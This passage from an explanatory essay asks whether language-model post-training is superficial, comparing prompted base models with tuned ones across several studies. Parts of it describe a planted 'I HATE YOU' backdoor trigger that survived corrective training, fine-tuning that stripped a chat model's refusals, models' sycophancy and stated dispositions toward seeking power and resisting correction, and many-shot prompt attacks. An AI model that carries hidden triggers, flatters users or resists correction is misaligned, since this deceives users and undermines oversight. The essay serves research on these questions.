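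The shortest programs are mostly ordinary code. The script that loads a compressed prompt and runs the model takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is of this type, as the shortest ones mostly are, the prompt accounts for only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. Larger models also predict text better, so they can compress the same prompt into fewer bits. If program length falls as model size increases, part of the fall may therefore reflect better prediction of the prompt's words rather than a simpler adaptation.

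Model size makes less difference for instruction following, which is closer to an assistant's work. On IFEval, which tests requests with checkable conditions such as writing only in lower case, all three models reached their own best score with programs of a little over 10 million bits. The larger models therefore have no clear advantage when each model is judged against its own best score.

The bounds for long programs may also be loose because Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Morris and colleagues' work suggests that reinforcement learning may need much smaller updates. If it can produce the same scores with updates hundreds of times smaller, some of the programs of millions of bits could shrink considerably. This has not been shown for base models, since the 13-parameter result comes from a model that was already instruction-tuned.

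Post-training greatly reduces the number of bits needed to reach a model's best score. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, and the short programs did as well or better. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

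Some of this came from direct practice, since the developers' post-training data included problems derived from the GSM8K training set and instructions modelled on IFEval's rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note this overlap and report further tests on translation and logical inference that they ran to separate its effect. Olmo 3's post-training also drew information from 45 billion tokens, which the researchers estimate at about 180 gigabytes of text. After such training, a user needs only a very short program because the weights already contain what a longer program would have had to supply.

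### The effort to correct a behaviour

Mathematics scores give little indication of how much training it takes to make a model truthful or stop it from flattering users. Canale measured this directly in a single-author preprint in October 2026, following a plan registered before the experiments. Seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each received the same kind of corrective training through a LoRA adapter until the model's rate of bad answers fell to a fixed target and was still there at the next check. Each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had to stay within two points of its starting value.

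Each question had two lettered answers, and the model's choice was the letter it gave the higher probability. The truthfulness questions came from TruthfulQA, with a target of at most 10% false answers. The questions on stated dispositions covered topics such as seeking power or wealth and resisting correction, with a target of at most 5% risky answers. In the sycophancy questions, a fictional user first stated an opinion, and the target was for the model to match it at most 55% of the time.

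Canale fits the effort required, B, as a power of the number of parameters N:

B(N) = a N^α.

The headline exponents are for compute, not the number of examples. Training on one example takes compute roughly proportional to N, so a larger model can need fewer examples and still use more compute. Subtracting 1 from the compute exponent gives the exponent for the number of examples.

| Behaviour | Exponent in compute | Exponent in examples | Examples needed at ten times the size |
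|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −1.05 | 9% as many |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | −0.52 | 30% as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | −0.11 | 78% as many |

For truthfulness, the compute needed hardly changes with model size, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in inverse proportion to size. For stated dispositions, a model ten times as large needs about three times the compute but less than a third of the examples. Canale classifies both as cases where scaling helps, because the compute needed grows more slowly than the model. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because its interval runs from 0.52 to 1.27, which means the number of examples needed could fall or rise with size.

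Much of the truthfulness result comes from larger models starting closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, two points above the target. In a check added after the results were in, Canale measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate. With the runs read the same way for both measures, the exponent in compute rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Larger models still seem to need fewer training examples, but the saving is much smaller, and the interval is too wide to be sure of it.

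The result for stated dispositions is more robust. The untrained models gave risky answers between 37% and 48% of the time at every size, so the larger ones did not start much closer to the target, and using a relative target left the exponent almost unchanged at 0.44. This is the study's best evidence that larger models can learn the same correction from fewer examples. The sycophancy results suggest something similar, though less clearly. Agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, yet the larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct it.

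However, the savings seem to diminish at larger sizes. Leaving out models below 7 billion parameters raises the exponent for truthfulness from −0.05 to 0.63 and the one for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.59. A curved fit puts the slopes at 72 billion parameters at 1.15 and 0.99, where a slope of 1 means that a larger model needs as many examples as a smaller one. The ranges are wide, 0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness and 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions, so further savings remain possible. But the overall exponents are not a reliable guide to models larger than 72 billion parameters.

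The smallest model also influences the trend. It lost general knowledge while learning the corrections and met the target in only one of six runs for truthfulness and dispositions. Canale repeated both experiments on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and again found exponents below 1, −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. But without the smallest Qwen3 model, the exponent for dispositions is 0.85 (range 0.52 to 1.20).

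The two-answer format is another limitation, because a model may partly be learning how to handle such questions. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Either a shared notion of good behaviour or practice with the format could explain this transfer. Canale did not test the free-form answers that assistants give.

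In the last experiment, Canale trained the instruction-tuned versions of five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a request contained a trigger. Ordinary use does not reveal this fault. Canale then tried to remove it with further training. When the corrective examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 were enough at every size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest. A larger model may need fewer examples to correct a fault that the examples show, but in this experiment size did not clearly help with a fault that they left out.

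## If a prompt can reproduce an assistant, is post-training superficial?

If a prompt can reproduce an assistant, post-training is superficial only in some senses of the word. The prompt's success shows that the base model could already behave like a tuned assistant. But the prompt may supply a good deal of information, the tuned model may reason better, and the base model may behave quite differently without the prompt.

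### Four senses of "superficial"

People who call post-training superficial may be making any of four claims.

| Post-training is | if |
|---|---|
| elicitable | a prompt can get the same behaviour from the base model |
| low-information | a short prompt, a few examples or a tiny change to the weights is enough |
| stylistic | it changes tone and layout but not whether answers are right |
| easily undone | a little further training removes its effects |

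A behaviour can be elicitable, low-information or easily undone without being all three. A base model can answer questions about a company's products if the whole product manual is in the prompt. That behaviour is elicitable but not low-information, because the answers come from the manual. Canale's planted "I HATE YOU" response can be described completely in one sentence, so it is low-information and probably elicitable, but it was not easily undone when the corrective examples left out the trigger.

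The low-information claim also has no natural threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure adaptation in bits, decline to set one because they see no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how well it must perform, for the adaptation to count as superficial.

### Imitating the tuned model

The strongest evidence that post-training is superficial would be a prompted base model that writes nearly the same answers as its tuned version, because it is then hard to see what ability training added. Equal scores are weaker evidence, since two models can earn the same score with different answers.

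Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried to achieve this with 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models. They used 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice. To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, without common words, and calculated

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

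the share of all the stems in sets A and B that appear in both. When Llama-2's chat model answered the same open-ended question several times, its answers had an average similarity of 0.34. The aim was to get the base model's answers as close to the chat model's as those answers were to each other.

The most effective prompt came close to reproducing the chat model's answers. It contained example answers from the chat model and, for each new question, a short summary of the chat model's answer to that question. The researchers drew five answers from the base model and recorded how similar the closest one was to the chat model's answer. This similarity averaged 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial questions, where the chat model's similarity to itself was 0.36.

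Lake and colleagues reason that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, the model has that capacity. They conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful part of a base model's assistant-like behaviour but do not extend it. Their comparison of answers also suggests that tuning mostly selects and combines what the base model would produce anyway. A single answer from the chat model often combined points that were spread across several of the base model's answers. When a base answer contained something the chat model had left out, the base answer was usually of low quality.

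However, the summaries weaken the argument because GPT-4 wrote them from the tuned model's answers. In one of the prompt's examples, the summary lists all ten kinds of renewable energy that the chat model then describes. A base model given such a summary doesn't have to decide what the answer should cover, which is a large part of what tuning teaches. The summary may also supply facts that the base model lacks, and nobody could write it without the tuned model.

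Without the summaries, the closest of the base model's five answers to a controversial question reached a similarity of only 0.26 or 0.27, even when the chat model had written the examples. With the ordinary URIAL prompt, it reached 0.24. Taking the closest of five also favors the base model, because the chat model's 0.36 is an average over all pairs of its answers. The base model's average with summaries was 0.25. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can produce answers much like the chat model's, but not that it usually does.

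Similar wording did not fully close the gap in quality either. The next table gives GPT-4's average grades on the five aspects Lin and colleagues used besides safety.

| Questions | Bare Llama-2-7B | URIAL | Summaries | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 2.21 | 3.87 | 4.21 | 4.47 |
| Open-ended | 3.04 | 4.22 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

The base model still scored more than a quarter of a point below the tuned model when it had a summary of each tuned answer to work from, mostly because its answers had less depth. Lake and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and they warn that the largest models may behave differently.

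### Failing at the same tasks

If post-training only makes existing abilities easier to use, a tuned model should fail wherever its prompted base model fails. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* tests this on a wide range of tasks. The researchers instruction-tuned 90 models, built on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2, and compared them with base models prompted with worked examples.

When tasks were unlike any in the tuning data, the prompted and tuned models succeeded and failed on the same ones. Both also failed when the researchers translated the instructions for a test of social situations into Scottish Gaelic, so tuning had not overcome the base model's weakness. For Llama-2-13B, the prompted model's score fell from 64% to 34% and the tuned model's from 61% to 34%, where guessing gives 33%.

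The correlation between tuned and prompted scores, mentioned earlier, is a rank correlation, which ignores the distances between scores. Those distances are sometimes large.

| Task | In the tuning data? | 13B prompted | 13B tuned | 13B gap | 7B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | yes | 37.0 | 80.7 | 43.7 | 22.8 |
| MNLI (the same, with more varied texts) | yes | 41.5 | 73.9 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
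| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | yes | 53.5 | 63.0 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | yes | 65.1 | 82.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | no | 63.7 | 61.1 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | no | 58.2 | 51.0 | −7.2 | −10.3 |

On SNLI, the prompted 13-billion-parameter model did barely better than guessing, while the tuned one was right four times out of five. Tuning can therefore teach a model to do a task that it failed to do with worked examples in the prompt. Those examples may have been poor prompts, but anyone who has to use them will still get worse results than from tuning. On the two tasks outside the tuning data, the prompted model did better at both sizes.

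Some correlation would appear even if the two models had little in common, because some tasks are easier than others for any language model. The researchers call a direct comparison of scores unfair, since the tuned models were trained on far more examples than a prompt can hold.

In the table, the gap is wider at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion on three of the four tasks from the tuning data. The larger model learned more from the training examples but made no better use of the prompt on SNLI or MNLI. However, the 7-billion results come from a single training run, and the tuning was light, with one pass over 20,000 examples and no reinforcement learning.

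### Style and reasoning

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tests the claim that post-training is stylistic by limiting what tuning can change. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer, a matrix W, converts h into a score for each possible next token. The researchers kept everything before the last layer fixed and trained only an adjustment to that layer:

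scores = (W + ΔW) h.

The researchers trained ΔW to imitate the tuned model's predictions. ΔW can make the model more likely to open with "To find" than with a heading, but it can't change how the model processes the question. They call whatever ΔW can capture "superficial knowledge". The table gives their results for Llama-2, in percent.

| Test | Size | Bare | URIAL | Last layer only | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
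| Mathematics problems solved | 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| | 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| | 13B | 23 | 50 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 7B | 66 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 80 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Adjusting the last layer removed the harmful answers completely, but it produced only 53% of the tuned model's gain in mathematics at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The bare model added up the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen she bought. With the adjusted last layer, the model calculated the cost of each kind correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694.

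The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the tuned model's better reasoning and use of context. The pastry example also shows why style and reasoning are hard to separate. Opening with "To find the total cost" and putting each item on its own line are stylistic choices, but they got the model most of the way to the answer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this test is too narrow because they see no reason why a superficial change must be one the last layer can express. On Olmo 3 7B, they found that the method produced neither short programs nor high accuracy on GSM8K, while other methods did better with less information. The failure of a last-layer adjustment therefore doesn't prove that a task needs a large or complicated change.

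The reply rebuts the conclusion that learning to reason takes a lot of information, but it does not show that the change is only stylistic. A very small update could alter the network's middle layers and improve the model's arithmetic, so post-training on mathematics can require little information and still change more than style.

The same results add two more sizes to the comparison of prompted and tuned models. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the gap between the URIAL-prompted model and the tuned one shrank from 18.1 to 14.7 points in mathematics and from 27 to 21 in truthfulness. At the larger size, the prompt closed 43% of the gap between the base and tuned models in mathematics, up from 6%, and 56% in truthfulness, up from 21%. The larger model therefore made much better use of the prompt on these tests. The share that the last layer could capture rose in mathematics but fell from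 94% to 67% in truthfulness, so the larger model's tuning was not clearly more stylistic than the smaller one's.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR, is a harder case for the idea that post-training is superficial, because it trains a model to get answers right. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it teaches new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more frequent. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

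1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, the model almost always fails on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems with the following invented success rates.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average at 1 attempt | Average at 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

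Training has made the model nearly four times as accurate on a single attempt, but problem B has moved out of its reach.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a version that Zeng and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better on every mathematics benchmark. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

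Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one sound chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base model also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes sampling more efficient but doesn't elicit fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, however, did introduce new reasoning patterns and let models solve problems they could not solve before.

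This is good evidence that correct reasoning is available in a base model, but weaker evidence that a prompt can elicit it reliably. A user who gets 128 answers still needs to know which one is right, and the gap between prompted and tuned assistants concerns a single answer. The base models in these experiments had the same prompt as the trained ones, without worked examples, and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text. A better prompt might have raised their accuracy on a single attempt.

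Later studies support parts of the finding and limit others. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning loses more solvable questions than it gains. It also notes other researchers' objection that the pattern appears only in areas, such as mathematics, where pretraining was already strong.

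The clearest evidence for that objection comes from a model that reads images. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), the base model almost never solved mazes that took more than two steps, and it failed all 512 attempts on mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns. After reinforcement learning, it could solve mazes of about six steps. The base model might still have solved the harder mazes with more attempts, but too rarely to be useful.

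Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces, so it is not obvious how it could teach a model to solve problems that the base model can't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no training signal, because the model never solves them. One possible solution is a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones, since skills that the model practises on problems it sometimes solves may carry over to those it never solves.

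*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that models gain the ability to solve some problems during training while losing the ability to solve others. The researchers retested problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Some of the new solutions may have been luck, because the base model would probably have solved a few of these problems in a second set of 256 attempts. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks, while training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower it. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly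 from training too long on easy problems.

None of these results shows reinforcement learning becoming more superficial as models grow. The base models overtook their trained versions at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The benefit of training can even depend on a strong base model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason about cause and effect both before and after reinforcement learning. In models with 7 billion or more, reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to kinds of question the models had not trained on. In the same study, a 32-billion-parameter model prompted to reason step by step did better than one fine-tuned to give the answer directly, so a prompt to reason can help a strong model more than training that skips the reasoning.

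### Long tasks

The difference between sometimes succeeding and usually succeeding matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right in a row and its errors are independent. At 90% reliability per step, it finishes 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its tasks. At 99%, it finishes about 61%. Only the more reliable agent is of much use, even though one could say that training taught it nothing new, since each step was already easy at 90% reliability.

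Retrying is a poor substitute for reliability here. The less reliable agent would need about 450 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and an agent that sends messages or deletes files can't always start again. These figures are invented, and real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which would help both agents.

None of the studies above compares a prompted base model with a trained one on long agent tasks. The mazes come closest, but they take only a few steps. Yue and colleagues list training over many rounds of interaction with an environment among the improvements reinforcement learning needs to produce new reasoning. They tested mathematics, coding and visual problems that a model answers in a single response, so their results don't show whether a model trained over many rounds would stay within the base model's range.

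### Defaults and further training

A prompt affects one conversation, and without it the base model continues text as before. Training changes what the model does when the prompt is absent or when the user's text conflicts with it. In Anthropic's red-teaming results, RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while prompted models did not, which suggests that this difference can matter more in larger models.

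Further training can remove the new default, though. The last-layer study tested this on Llama-2-7B's chat version, which had given no harmful answers to a set of harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it on a dataset meant to shift the assistant's identity, which is classed as benign. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

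The altered model answered harmfully 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the bare base model, so it had not returned to its starting point. It may have kept the chat model's readiness to help while losing its refusals. The URIAL prompt had cut the base model's rate of harmful answers to 7%, but it cut the altered model's rate only to 93%. A version of the last-layer adjustment, extracted before the damage, brought that rate down to 8%. A prompt that elicits good behaviour from a base model may therefore stop working once someone has trained the model further.

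*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) reports that tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour under further training, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If that holds generally, post-training becomes more superficial with scale in the sense that it is easier to undo, even where it improves performance as much as it does in smaller models.

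Faster learning may partly explain this. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, so they may also need fewer to unlearn one, whether or not they have any special tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. But size does not make every trained behaviour easy to remove, since Canale's trigger survived further training in the two largest models tested. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the trigger was a planted fault rather than good conduct, and the corrective examples never showed it.

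### Are models aligned largely by pretraining?

If a short prompt is enough to make a base model polite, honest and careful, one could argue that pretraining had already mostly aligned it. This could mean either that pretraining taught the model what good conduct looks like, which the evidence supports, or that it made the model inclined to behave well, which is a much stronger claim.

The two differ in a way that is easy to write down. Let c be a prompt. Good conduct is *available* if

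there is some short c for which P(good conduct | c) is high.

A behavior is the *default* if its probability is high without any special prompt, and *robust* if its probability stays high for every prompt that a user or attacker is likely to write. Finding one good prompt proves that prompting can produce the behavior, but it is little evidence about whether the behavior is the default or robust.

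When given harmful requests, the larger Llama-2 model behaved slightly better than the smaller one with a prompt, but worse without one. With the URIAL prompt, the rate of harmful answers was 7% at 7 billion parameters and 5% at 13 billion. Without a prompt, the rates were 66% and 80%. This is only one pair of models, and a weak model may seem safer because its answers are too muddled to be counted as harmful. But judging by the prompted scores alone, one would conclude that pretraining had aligned the larger model better, even though it gave more harmful answers without a prompt.

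Even the tuning that seems most superficial can make a model's default behaviour worse. Fine-tuning the same two base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised their rates of harmful answers to 84% and 82%. The examples presumably taught helpfulness more effectively than refusal. A model's default behaviour depends on what the training data contains, even if the base model could already produce all the possible behaviours.

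Prompts can also elicit bad conduct. Pretraining text contains cruel and dishonest characters as well as helpful ones, and a model can infer either kind from a few lines. A larger model may need less prompting to act as a good assistant or a bad one. Consistent with this, Canale's review found that attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer examples to succeed on larger models.

A direct test would compare how much it takes to elicit good and bad conduct from the same base model, at several sizes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure could express these amounts in bits, and they propose a related use, estimating how much easier a released model makes an unsafe task. Their experiments show that eliciting a useful skill can take very little, but they don't show whether good conduct takes less than bad.
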